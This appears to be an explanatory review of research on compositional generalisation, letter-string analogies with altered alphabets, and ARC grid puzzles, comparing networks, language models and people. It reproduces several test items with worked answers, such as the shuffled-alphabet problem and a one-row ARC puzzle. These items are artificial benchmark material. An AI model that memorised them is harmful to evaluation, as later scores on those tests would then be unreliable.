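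The network's trouble with the new question is a real inconsistency, though the easier question alone doesn't show it. The answer to the easier question is six green discs, whose order doesn't matter, so a network could muddle "kiki" completely and still get it right. But Lake and Baroni's ten questions also included "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif", which has the same form and does depend on the order. A network that got all ten right must have handled that one.

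Across 4,320 assignments, the network answered the new question correctly 1,993 times, or 46%. Another 1,045 answers fit a reading in which "fep" surrounds everything after it, though the examples give little support for this, since "zup" takes only single colours there. The remaining 1,282 answers don't fit any reading.

Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the fixed order of the examples might be to blame, so they shuffled it. Accuracy rose to 64%. It also depended on which colour played the part of "gazzer":

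| Held-out colour | Examples in fixed order | Examples shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 62% | 73% |
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
| Red | 54% | 76% |
| Purple | 50% | 69% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |

Shuffling the examples helped with every colour, so Lake was partly right. But neither the order of the examples nor the colour changes what the words mean, so "three times" should be no harder to apply to yellow than to green.

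Woydt and colleagues independently found similar problems. In the language on which their chosen network did worst, it got 41% of answers right and kept confusing a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice". In the only example of "twice", a colour word followed by both words gave six discs. If both had meant "three times", it would have given nine. With a moment's thought, a person could work this out from the other examples of "thrice". Woydt and colleagues seem to have used the version of the network trained partly on human-like mistakes, so their result is weaker evidence than Goodale and Mascarenhas's.

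### How new a rule can be

The training languages contained only rules that produce between two and eight discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas changed "wif" so that it repeated a colour a different number of times. The network failed when the number was one or nine, even when the examples already included the question and the network only had to copy the answer.

Repeating a colour nine times is a harsh test, because training never required an answer of more than eight discs. Producing it once is a fairer test, because there can hardly be a simpler rule. If "dax wif" is yellow and "blicket wif" is pink, then "wif" does nothing. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network without any rules of length four. It could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although it had practised with shorter and longer rules.

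Lake and Baroni's own results on new rules look much better. In their supplement, they tested networks on 26 rules that had never come up in training. One of these turned "dax" and "fep" with a rule word between them into red red red yellow red red yellow red. The best networks got over 99% right, but all 26 rules produced eight discs, a length that training had covered. Together, the two experiments suggest that the network can learn a new arrangement of discs if it has practised with outputs of that length.

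Many of the other "new" languages also reused combinations of rules from training. Woydt and colleagues found that, ignoring the names of the words, 179 of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking the network used a combination that had already occurred in some training language. The network could score well on these partly by remembering combinations and filling in the colours.

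Lake and Baroni had acknowledged in 2023 that their method does not automatically handle forms of generalisation that the network has not practised. When they used similar training on SCAN and COGS, the error rate on the held-out "jump" commands fell to 0.22%, but it stayed at 100% for SCAN's length split and for new sentence structures in COGS. The failures at one and nine therefore confirm a limit they had already conceded. The failure at four goes beyond what they conceded, since one would hope that practice with three and five would be enough.

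Goodale and Mascarenhas think the method itself is partly responsible. The network's weights never change after training, so it cannot take in a word outside its small vocabulary. They would rather call the method pretraining than meta-learning, and they contrast it with an older technique, model-agnostic meta-learning, which keeps adjusting the weights for each new task. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, prefer the fixed network. They argue that it learns a procedure for learning, while the older technique learns only a good starting point, and that it often performs better if the network is powerful enough. That may be true for the range of tasks practised, but Irie and Lake agree that the method is limited outside that range.

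### How systematic people are

People got almost a fifth of the original questions wrong, so a network doesn't have to be perfect to be as systematic as they are. Nobody has given people the 100 new questions, as Goodale and Mascarenhas admit. They strongly suspect that people would do better than the network, and think it was up to Lake and Baroni to check before declaring the challenge met.

The figure of 51 out of 100 is hard to interpret without a human baseline. People might also stumble over "fep zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which is not easy to read. They are much less likely to get it right four times as often with green as with yellow, or to learn "three times" and "five times" but not "four times". These are guesses, but testing them should not take long, since Lake and Baroni's participants took 23 minutes on average.

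Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argue for networks on the basis of human imperfection. They say that people rely on habits that depart from the rules, and that networks trained in this way capture the variety of human answers better than pure symbol systems do. Their evidence includes a comparison in the 2023 study, where Lake and Baroni calculated the probability that each model assigned to people's answers. The scores are logarithms of these probabilities, so a score closer to zero is better.

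| Model | Task with examples | Task without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules with random slips | −538.8 | not tested |
| Correct rules with human habits | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| Network trained on rules and human-like mistakes | −358.1 | −693.1 |

On the main task, the network predicts people's answers much better than a symbol system that makes random slips, but only as well as one with the human habits built in. The improvement there came from including people's habits, which a symbol system can have as well as a network can. The network is well ahead only on the task without examples. For that task, Lake and Baroni trained it on some participants' answers and had it predict the others', while the symbol system had just the three habits they had programmed into it. So the claim in "Whither symbols" holds for pure symbol systems but is weaker against symbol systems with some psychology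 added.

The network's fit to people also has limits. In a further experiment by Lake and Baroni, people gave a new word a new meaning 68% of the time, and less often when the examples counted against it. A network that had not trained on this experiment did so 98% of the time, whether or not the examples counted against it. It matched people only after training on their answers.

Goodale and Mascarenhas object that the goal was never to imitate people. The network they tested had trained only on correct answers, which made it the best candidate for a model of pure competence, and it was still unsystematic. Its errors are therefore hard to excuse as failures of performance rather than competence. If the aim is instead to reproduce what people do, mistakes included, success is interesting for psychology but doesn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn.

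### Why systematic behaviour might not be enough

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that the network would not have met the challenge even if it had answered all 100 new questions correctly, because Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic.

They imagine a language with only four sentences, which could be "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bob", "Bob sees Ann" and "Bob sees Bob". A mind could store the four meanings in a list, like LOOK-UP with its table of distances, and its behaviour would be perfectly systematic. Suppose that everyone who speaks this language understands all four sentences. The list doesn't explain this, since a list with three entries would work just as well. If people instead build the sentences from two names and a verb, it is clear why they understand all four.

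Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, similarly distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representations, and say that most tests measure only the behaviour. They add that a system with the behaviour but not the representations would be a breakthrough, because Fodor and Pylyshyn held that systematic behaviour requires systematic representations. A test score can therefore matter a great deal to the argument, but only together with evidence about the system's representations.

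This argument is sound as far as it goes, since a list can produce the right behaviour and the 2023 study is almost entirely about behaviour. But it isn't obvious that symbol systems do any better. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, recount an objection from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa. A machine can build sentences from the parts "John", "Mary" and "loves" using a program that allows "John loves Mary" but forbids "Mary loves John". This machine isn't systematic, so having parts and rules doesn't guarantee systematicity either.

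Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that such a machine needs an extra restriction that makes it more complicated, because symbol systems are systematic by default. This is a reasonable reply, but it lowers the standard for an explanation, which now has to show only that minds would naturally be systematic, not that they must be.

By that standard, practice might count as an explanation too. Irie and Lake argue that networks were unsystematic because nothing in their training rewarded them for combining things in new ways. But children keep meeting new words and often have to use them in new combinations right away. If everyone gets this practice, we would expect anyone who understands "John loves Mary" to understand "Mary loves John" too. The idea also fits some evidence that preschool children can combine functions in ways that infants cannot, although that difference could be due to maturing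 as well as practice.

This explanation currently has two problems. First, Irie and Lake know of no network that has been successfully trained this way on anything like a child's experience. Second, systems of rules generated all 100,000 practice languages, so the training material was systematic from the start. If people learn systematicity from language, someone still has to explain why languages are systematic, and Fodor and Pylyshyn would say it is because their speakers' minds are systematic.

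Griffiths and colleagues partly accept this. They think symbols are the right way to describe the problems minds have to solve, and that networks are the better account of how minds solve them. Their view is closer to Goodale and Mascarenhas's than the titles of the two papers suggest. Goodale and Mascarenhas allow that a mind might store its four sentences as a list, as long as some level of description explains why there are four. The two groups still disagree about whether it is enough for symbols to describe the problem, or whether they have to describe the mind itself.

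Neither Irie and Lake nor Griffiths and colleagues discuss the new test questions, although an early version of the critique dates from 2023. Lake has, however, worked on how such a network gets its answers. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, trained an even smaller transformer on a simpler version of the task, where it got 98% right on new languages. They then traced how it produced an answer. Suppose that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, that "A S D" gives pink red, and that the question is "B S A":

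1. The network marks each colour with the position of its letter in the question. A is third, so red gets "third". B is first, so blue gets "first".
2. It marks each colour in the example's answer with the position of its letter in the example. Pink comes from D, which is third in "A S D", so pink gets "third".
3. The example's answer starts with pink, marked "third". The network looks for the colour marked "third" in the question and produces red.
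4. It does the same for the next position and produces blue.

When Tang and colleagues swapped the position marks of A and B inside the network, its attention moved from red to blue, as this account predicts. They could not change the whole answer, because several parts of the network do the same job.

Unlike a list, this procedure works the same way whichever letters fill the positions, so it explains why a network that can answer "B S A" can also answer "A S B". Goodale and Mascarenhas found this kind of explanation missing, though here it covers only one tiny network on one simple task. A single systematic network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but, as Woydt and colleagues point out, a training method that reliably produced such networks would. Lake and Baroni's training is not yet that reliable, since some of their runs failed to learn the task properly and one of the best had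 trouble with yellow.

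## Letter-string analogies and altered alphabets

Lake and Baroni gave their participants 14 examples of each language. An analogy problem gives only one example, and the solver must decide which rule it illustrates. Psychologists use these problems to test whether people can see that two different things share a pattern of relations. The scores are also among the best measures of fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about new problems.

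The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced letter-string analogies in the 1980s, because they require hardly any knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet. Melanie Mitchell, who developed them further with Hofstadter, gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*: if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to? Most people say pqrt, because the last letter of abc moved one place along the alphabet. But other rules fit the example too:

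- Replace the last letter with d, which gives pqrd.
- Move the third letter along one place, which gives pqss.
- Replace every c with d, which leaves pqrs as it is.

Nothing in the example rules these out. Researchers mark pqrt as correct because people tend to agree on it. A model that answers pqrd has still found a pattern, though a more literal one.

### GPT-3 and the college students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem, with no training on them:

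- **Digit matrices** are three-by-three grids with the last cell blank. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 _, the answer is 6. Webb and colleagues invented these for the study, modelling them on a visual intelligence test called Raven's Progressive Matrices.
- **Letter strings** involved six kinds of change, such as sorting the letters or removing a repeated one. Harder versions added up to three "generalisations", such as going from letters to numbers or reversing the order.
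- **Verbal analogies** were multiple-choice questions of the form "hot is to cold as tall is to what?"
- **Story analogies** asked which of two stories had the same causes and effects as a third.

The table compares GPT-3's odds of answering correctly with those of students at the University of California, Los Angeles. If students get a problem right half the time, an odds ratio of 1.88 would mean that GPT-3 gets it right about 65% of the time.

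| Task | Students | Odds ratio, GPT-3 to students |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices, writing the answer | 40 | 1.88 |
| Digit matrices, choosing from a list | 40 | 6.27 |
| Letter strings | 57 | 1.76 |
| Stories | 54 | 0.37 |

On verbal analogies, GPT-3 did as well as people or better on three sets of questions and slightly worse on a fourth. It did much worse than people only on story analogies. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores of 67% for GPT-3 and 85% for people. When the stories were about different sorts of things, GPT-3 was not reliably better than guessing.

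Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. Their best evidence is probably the digit matrices, since GPT-3 could not have seen those problems before. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) confirmed the digit-matrix results with a different model, Mixtral-8x7B, in a replication also titled *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. GPT-3 also tended to do poorly on the same kinds of letter-string problems as the students did. But these problems use the ordinary alphabet, which appears throughout a model's training data, often in order, so GPT-3 might have been continuing familiar sequences without a general concept of "next".

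### Changing the alphabet

A counterfactual task takes a familiar problem and changes one of its conventions. A solver that relies on familiar material rather than a general skill should do worse on the changed version. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with 11 tasks. GPT-4 did substantially worse on the altered versions, but well enough to suggest that it wasn't only reciting.

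A weakness of this method is that the altered version may be harder for some unrelated reason. Testers can guard against this by giving both versions to people and checking separately that the solver understands the new convention.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, applied the idea to letter strings by shuffling the alphabet into the order `xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse`.

In this alphabet, if b f z t changes to b f z n, what does p d i c change to?

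1. The letters b, f, z and t are consecutive here, and n comes right after t. So the last letter has moved one place along.
2. The letters p, d, i and c are also consecutive, and s comes right after c.
3. The answer is p d i s.

The wrong answers can also indicate the kind of mistake made. Someone who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would write p d i d, and someone who copied the change literally would write p d i n.

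Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version of this experiment. They shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, and also made alphabets out of symbols. They recruited 263 people online and tested three OpenAI models. These are the average scores across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one:

| Generalisations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
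|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Symbols count only towards the first two rows, and GPT-3's score in the second row leaves them out.

On problems with no generalisations, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar and did worst on symbols. The contrast was weaker on the other problems because both people and models did badly. People's scores dropped substantially when a problem combined symbols with one generalisation. So the evidence that people can handle any alphabet comes from the easiest problems.

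Lewis and Mitchell's participants also beat all three models on the simplest problems in the ordinary alphabet, where GPT-3 had outscored the students. GPT-3 scored about the same in both studies, but the online participants did better than the students had. Whether a model is "above human level" on such a test therefore depends a good deal on which humans took it.

Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models could follow the order of the new alphabets before attributing low scores to poor reasoning. In shuffled alphabets, GPT-4 always gave the correct next letter and gave the correct previous letter at least 97% of the time. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 made more mistakes, especially with letters that had moved. Not knowing the order of the letters therefore doesn't explain the low scores, at least for GPT-4.

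### Moving the blank and rewording the stories

Lewis and Mitchell altered the digit matrices in two ways: in one version they replaced the digits with symbols, and in the other they put the blank in a random cell. For example, the second version might have the rows 6 6 6, 9 9 9 and 8 _ 8, where the missing number is 8.

| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
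| Symbols for digits | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Blank in a random cell | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |

The models beat people on the first two versions but did much worse than people on the third. Replacing the numbers with symbols made almost no difference, so the models weren't relying on familiar numbers. They seem to have relied on the blank being at the end, where a system trained to predict the next token only has to continue the text. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it had understood the layout. GPT-3.5 located it in six.

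The story problems raised a different worry. In one, a mule finds some pears that look rotten and wants one to check whether he is right, but can't reach them. In the matching story, a girl thinks some records look bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the non-matching story, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides they are probably boring. The events are similar, but her low opinion of the records now results from not getting them, when it should be her reason for wanting to try them.

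Lewis and Mitchell noticed that the matching story often followed the original sentence by sentence, which could provide a shortcut. After they reworded it, GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, they couldn't tell whether GPT-4's larger drop was due to chance, and GPT-4 still did no worse than people. The order of the answers affected GPT-4 more clearly. It got all 18 problems right when the matching story came first, and 13 when it came second. People scored 78% either way.

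### Letting GPT-4 run code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabets test something besides analogy. They argued that a model has to convert letters into positions in an unfamiliar list, which requires counting, and that language models are bad at counting. If so, counting is an auxiliary demand, and the low scores are weak evidence that models can't reason by analogy.

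Webb and colleagues tested this with Hodel and West's alphabet. Some problems moved a letter one place and others moved it two. GPT-4 by itself got 21.7% right, while a version that could write and run code did about as well as people.

One problem in Webb and colleagues' 2024 preprint was to work out what k w b f changes to if q a h v changes to q a h m. GPT-4 wrote code to look up each letter's position, counting from zero. The code put v at 15 and m at 17, so GPT-4 moved f two places as well, from 6 to 8, which is t, and answered k w b t.

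Webb and colleagues used good controls. They didn't tell GPT-4 to use code or that positions mattered. When they told the version that could run code not to do so, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from running code. A second, newly shuffled alphabet gave nearly the same results as the first, so GPT-4 was probably not remembering published answers. When asked how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 without code was right only 10.8% of the time. Reasoning in writing helped somewhat, but GPT-4 still scored well below people.

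When it could use code, GPT-4 found the right rule in an alphabet it had never seen and explained the rule accurately. These results make it hard to argue that it solved the original problems only by imitating its training data. Its failures without code are therefore weak evidence that it can't reason by analogy.

Lewis and Mitchell objected that the problems don't require positions. In an altered alphabet, a solver can see that n comes after t without knowing that b is the sixth letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell had also deliberately kept arithmetic out of letter strings. The objection is strong for problems that move a letter one place, but weaker for those that move it two, because the solver then has to count.

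GPT-4 could name the letter after t but could not reliably say how far t is from n. These findings are compatible because continuing a list is different from recognising how two of its members are related. But recognising relations is a large part of what an analogy test is supposed to measure. If GPT-4 doesn't recognise that t and n are neighbours until it runs code, it's not obvious that counting is separate from the ability being tested.

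Besides counting, the code replaced unfamiliar letter sequences with very familiar numbers, turning b f z t and b f z n into 5 6 7 8 and 5 6 7 9. Webb and colleagues accept this, and point out that people also solve strange problems by turning them into familiar ones. That seems right, but the code removed both the need to count and the unfamiliar alphabet, so we can't tell from the experiment which was GPT-4's original obstacle.

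The results for each type of problem support both sides to some extent. In the preprint, GPT-4 with code got 70 of 120 problems right. It solved 19 of the 20 in which the last letter moves along the alphabet, where numbers help most. It failed all 20 in which one letter is out of place and needs replacing, although 16 of those answers fitted some other valid rule. On one type of problem with a step of two, it got 9 out of 10 wrong. It used code to measure the step only in the problem it got right, and assumed a step of one in the other nine.

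Webb and colleagues tested only letters, so their reply doesn't cover the symbol alphabets. Counting also doesn't seem to explain why moving the blank in a digit matrix lowered GPT-4's score by more than 30 points.

The system that passed the test was GPT-4 together with a program that runs code, which *Machine understanding* would call an embedded system. Such a system is reasonable to test, since people might use pencil and paper. But Lewis and Mitchell's claim was about GPT-4 answering directly, so this result doesn't refute it.

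### Children, Greek letters and symbols

College students may not be the most useful comparison if the question is whether a model has a basic human ability. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, whose co-authors include Mitchell, tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024. The problems were easier than Lewis and Mitchell's. Each alphabet had five, and the same five rules came up in the same order each time. The first alphabet was the ordinary Latin one, the second was Greek, and the third was a list of symbols that starts like this:

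`* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`

If `* @` changes to `* %`, then `~ $` changes to `~ {`, because `%` comes after `@` in the list and `{` comes after `$`.

| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |

All four models got worse as the alphabets became less familiar, but the adults and children did not. GPT-4o was nearly as good as the adults in the Latin alphabet but worse than the children with symbols. Llama was still ahead of the children in Greek, so the models had trouble mainly with the symbols.

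The comparison was reasonably fair. The models could see their earlier questions and answers, as people could remember theirs, and they got a worked example that people didn't. But Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to 10 tokens, so the models couldn't work anything out in writing. They also marked literal answers as wrong. These made up 13% of GPT-4o's answers and 21% of Gemma's, while people gave none. A model that prefers literal rules has different habits from a child but may be no less able.

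Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models directly which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude did well in all three alphabets, but its analogy score still fell from 68% to 46%. GPT-4o did well in Latin and Greek, but its analogy score fell by 22 points between them. Trouble counting positions in an alphabet therefore can't fully explain the drop for these two models. It may explain most of the drop for Llama, which also had trouble counting positions in the symbol alphabet.

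Going backwards through an alphabet was especially hard. Stevenson and colleagues suggest this is because language models learn to predict what comes next. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models with the ordinary alphabet. Given two examples, the models mostly solved problems in which the last letter moves forward. When the first letter had to move back, Gemma got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. The children in Stevenson and colleagues' study also struggled, getting only 38% on the problem that involved going backwards, about the same as GPT-4o.

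### Whether the gap has closed

The University of Amsterdam announced Stevenson and colleagues' results in December 2025 under the headline *An 8 year old defeats AI*. By then the models they had tested were more than a year old, and none was a reasoning model. Lewis and Mitchell also left testing reasoning models to later work.

The gap was real for models from 2023 and 2024 that answered directly, though GPT-4 closed it on one shuffled-alphabet test by running code. It is still unclear whether the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 have closed it, because the recent results come from other kinds of analogy test and are mixed.

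*Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports scores of 83% to 91% on analogical reasoning questions, with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at the top, but the questions used no altered alphabets. In an experiment described in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), Claude 3, which is not a reasoning model, matched people on a different kind of symbolic analogy, while GPT-4 and Llama did worse. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *ARCANA*, found that a range of language models still did clearly worse than people on "far" analogies, which connect things that look nothing alike. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models*, write that no one has systematically assessed analogy and metaphor in systems as recent as GPT-5.2.

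A current reasoning model can very likely work out p d i s, because it can number the alphabet in writing, much as GPT-4 did in code, and check its answer before giving it. Researchers have also found symbol-like mechanisms inside language models that could support this kind of reasoning. But a correct answer reached by numbering the letters would not answer Lewis and Mitchell's objection. A better test would use only steps of one place, forbid code, and compare models that write out their reasoning with the same models answering directly. If the direct answers still got worse with unfamiliar symbols, that would suggest the models had learned to work around the difficulty but still couldn't identify the next symbol in an unfamiliar alphabet as readily as an eight-year-old can.

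## ARC puzzles, the rules behind the answers, and the effect of test conditions

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Unlike letter-string analogies, they don't even require knowing the alphabet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

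The rules behind ARC puzzles are meant to use only concepts that people have from early childhood. Chollet took these concepts from research on infants by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who calls them core knowledge. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) list them as objects, number, and basic geometric and spatial relations, which would include one thing being inside another. Solvers must also assume that a simple rule is a better guess than a complicated one. Chollet argued that a test built on these concepts allows a fair comparison between people and machines.

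### A puzzle with one row

ARC grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, but a puzzle can also be tiny. People see the colours, while models usually get text with an arbitrary number for each colour. This example has made-up colours but follows a real puzzle that Beger and colleagues discuss:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 3 5 8 8 (green, green, grey, light blue, light blue) | 5 (grey) |
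| Example 2 | 2 4 7 (red, yellow, orange) | 4 (yellow) |
| Test | 6 1 9 (magenta, blue, maroon) | ? |

1. In the first example, grey is the only colour that appears once, so the rule might be to keep the colour that appears once.
2. In the second example, every colour appears once, so that rule doesn't say which to keep.
3. In both examples, the output is the colour in the middle.
4. The middle colour in the test is blue, so the answer is 1.

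Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different rule for the real puzzle, which was to take the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule also fits both examples above. In the first, 5 is the only number that occurs once, and in the second, 4 is the second smallest of 2, 4 and 7. But in the test it gives 6, which is wrong.

If the test row had been 1 6 9, both rules would have given 6, and a grader who saw only the answer could not have known which rule was used. The same thing happened in the real puzzle, where Claude's rule produced the right grid.

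### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Progress on ARC was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 contest got about 20% right, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run contests on the puzzles. The winning program tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), gives scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

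In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was tested on 100 private ARC puzzles. It scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). People average 64% on a somewhat easier public set. Chollet noted when he announced the result that OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, but he still considered the result a surprising and important advance.

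The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and the original is now called ARC-AGI-1. People take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The later scores below come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize's *Results*, and Faisal's news report *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which covers the contest results that the foundation released on 4 December 2026.

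| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, with the most computing | 87.5% | – |
| 2025 contest | NVARC, the winning entry | – | 24.0% |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| 2026 contest | Fields Model, the winning entry | – | 91.3% |

Yi-Chia Chen, who built Fields Model, won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, as EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. Three other teams passed the 85% target. Contest entries run offline, with a computing budget that ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* listed as $50 for 120 puzzles in July 2026. So by the end of 2026 neither version was hard for the best systems, and solving ARC-AGI-2 no longer took enormous amounts of computing.

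It is less clear how general an ability these scores measure. According to Faisal, a network with only 76 million adjustable numbers, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the contest's public leaderboard. The previous year's winner scored 24% on the private puzzles. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, but the result suggests that a small network built for ARC-AGI-2 can solve a substantial share of its puzzles.

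The foundation suspects that large models have practised too much on puzzles like ARC's. A company can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, and can then train the model on millions of the results. The private puzzles would still be new to the model, but similar to many it had trained on. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are ARC's colour codes, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. This shows that Gemini had come across ARC material, which is all over the web, but not that Google had trained it on millions of puzzles.

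Beger and colleagues tested for the effects of such practice by replacing the digits with symbols, such as `!` for 0 and `?` for 1. This leaves every puzzle's rule unchanged. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each public set:

| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

GPT-5.2 apparently relied somewhat on the familiar digits, perhaps because they allow rules like Claude's. Symbols may also be harder for a model to process for some unrelated reason, and Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. But even with symbols, GPT-5.2 matched the human average of 64% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so practice with the usual format can't explain all of its success.

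### Asking models for their rules

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced simpler puzzles to check whether solvers grasp particular concepts. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with ten puzzles for each. Each puzzle has three test grids, making 480 test grids in total.

Beger and colleagues, who include Melanie Mitchell, gave these puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the rule in words as well as the output grid. They compared the answers with those of people who had taken part in the 2023 study. They then classified each rule as the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or an incorrect one that didn't fit them. These are the results when the models received text and could run Python code:

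| Solver | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

The last three columns cover only answers with a correct grid. o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but it failed to state the intended rule for more than a quarter of its correct grids, compared with about a tenth for people.

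The human figure is uncertain because it leaves out 19% of people's rules, which were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those people had the wrong rule in mind, only 74% of people's correct grids would have come with the intended rule, about the same as for o3 and Gemini. That is unlikely, but the real gap could well be smaller than the one in the table. People also saw coloured pictures, so they could not have used rules about colour numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they were given the puzzles as text.

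### What the unintended rules were like

In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude and one human participant stated that rule. Gemini sorted the objects by size, used the colour numbers to break ties, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid. o3's stated rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which didn't even fit the examples.

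Other unintended rules used a feature that usually accompanies the right answer. For a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one with the lowest density, meaning the fewest visible cells relative to the size of the box around it. This often works because the shapes on top hide part of the one below. It would fail if a shape on top were hollow and the bottom shape mostly visible.

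Some of the classifications are debatable. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini removed magenta cells that were next to a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this rule as a substitute for the concept of containment, but being able to reach the edge without crossing a shape is close to what "outside" means. Gemini's rule still isn't quite right, because it would miss cells in the middle of a thick magenta blob, whose neighbours are all magenta.

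Beger and colleagues don't regard unintended rules as mistakes, but such rules appear less reliable in their results. o3 produced the right grid about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. The percentages for Gemini are almost the same. Rules that fit the examples by coincidence often fail on the test grid, so which rule a model uses matters even to someone who cares only about what the model can do.

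A stated rule is also imperfect evidence of how a model found its answer. More than 90% of the rules matched the accompanying grid, but a model could work out a grid in one way and describe it in another. The rules also varied between attempts. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the test items three times, each model's rules got the same classification all three times in only about 55% of cases. A model that states an unintended rule may therefore still be able to find the intended one. Across the text conditions, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the test items.

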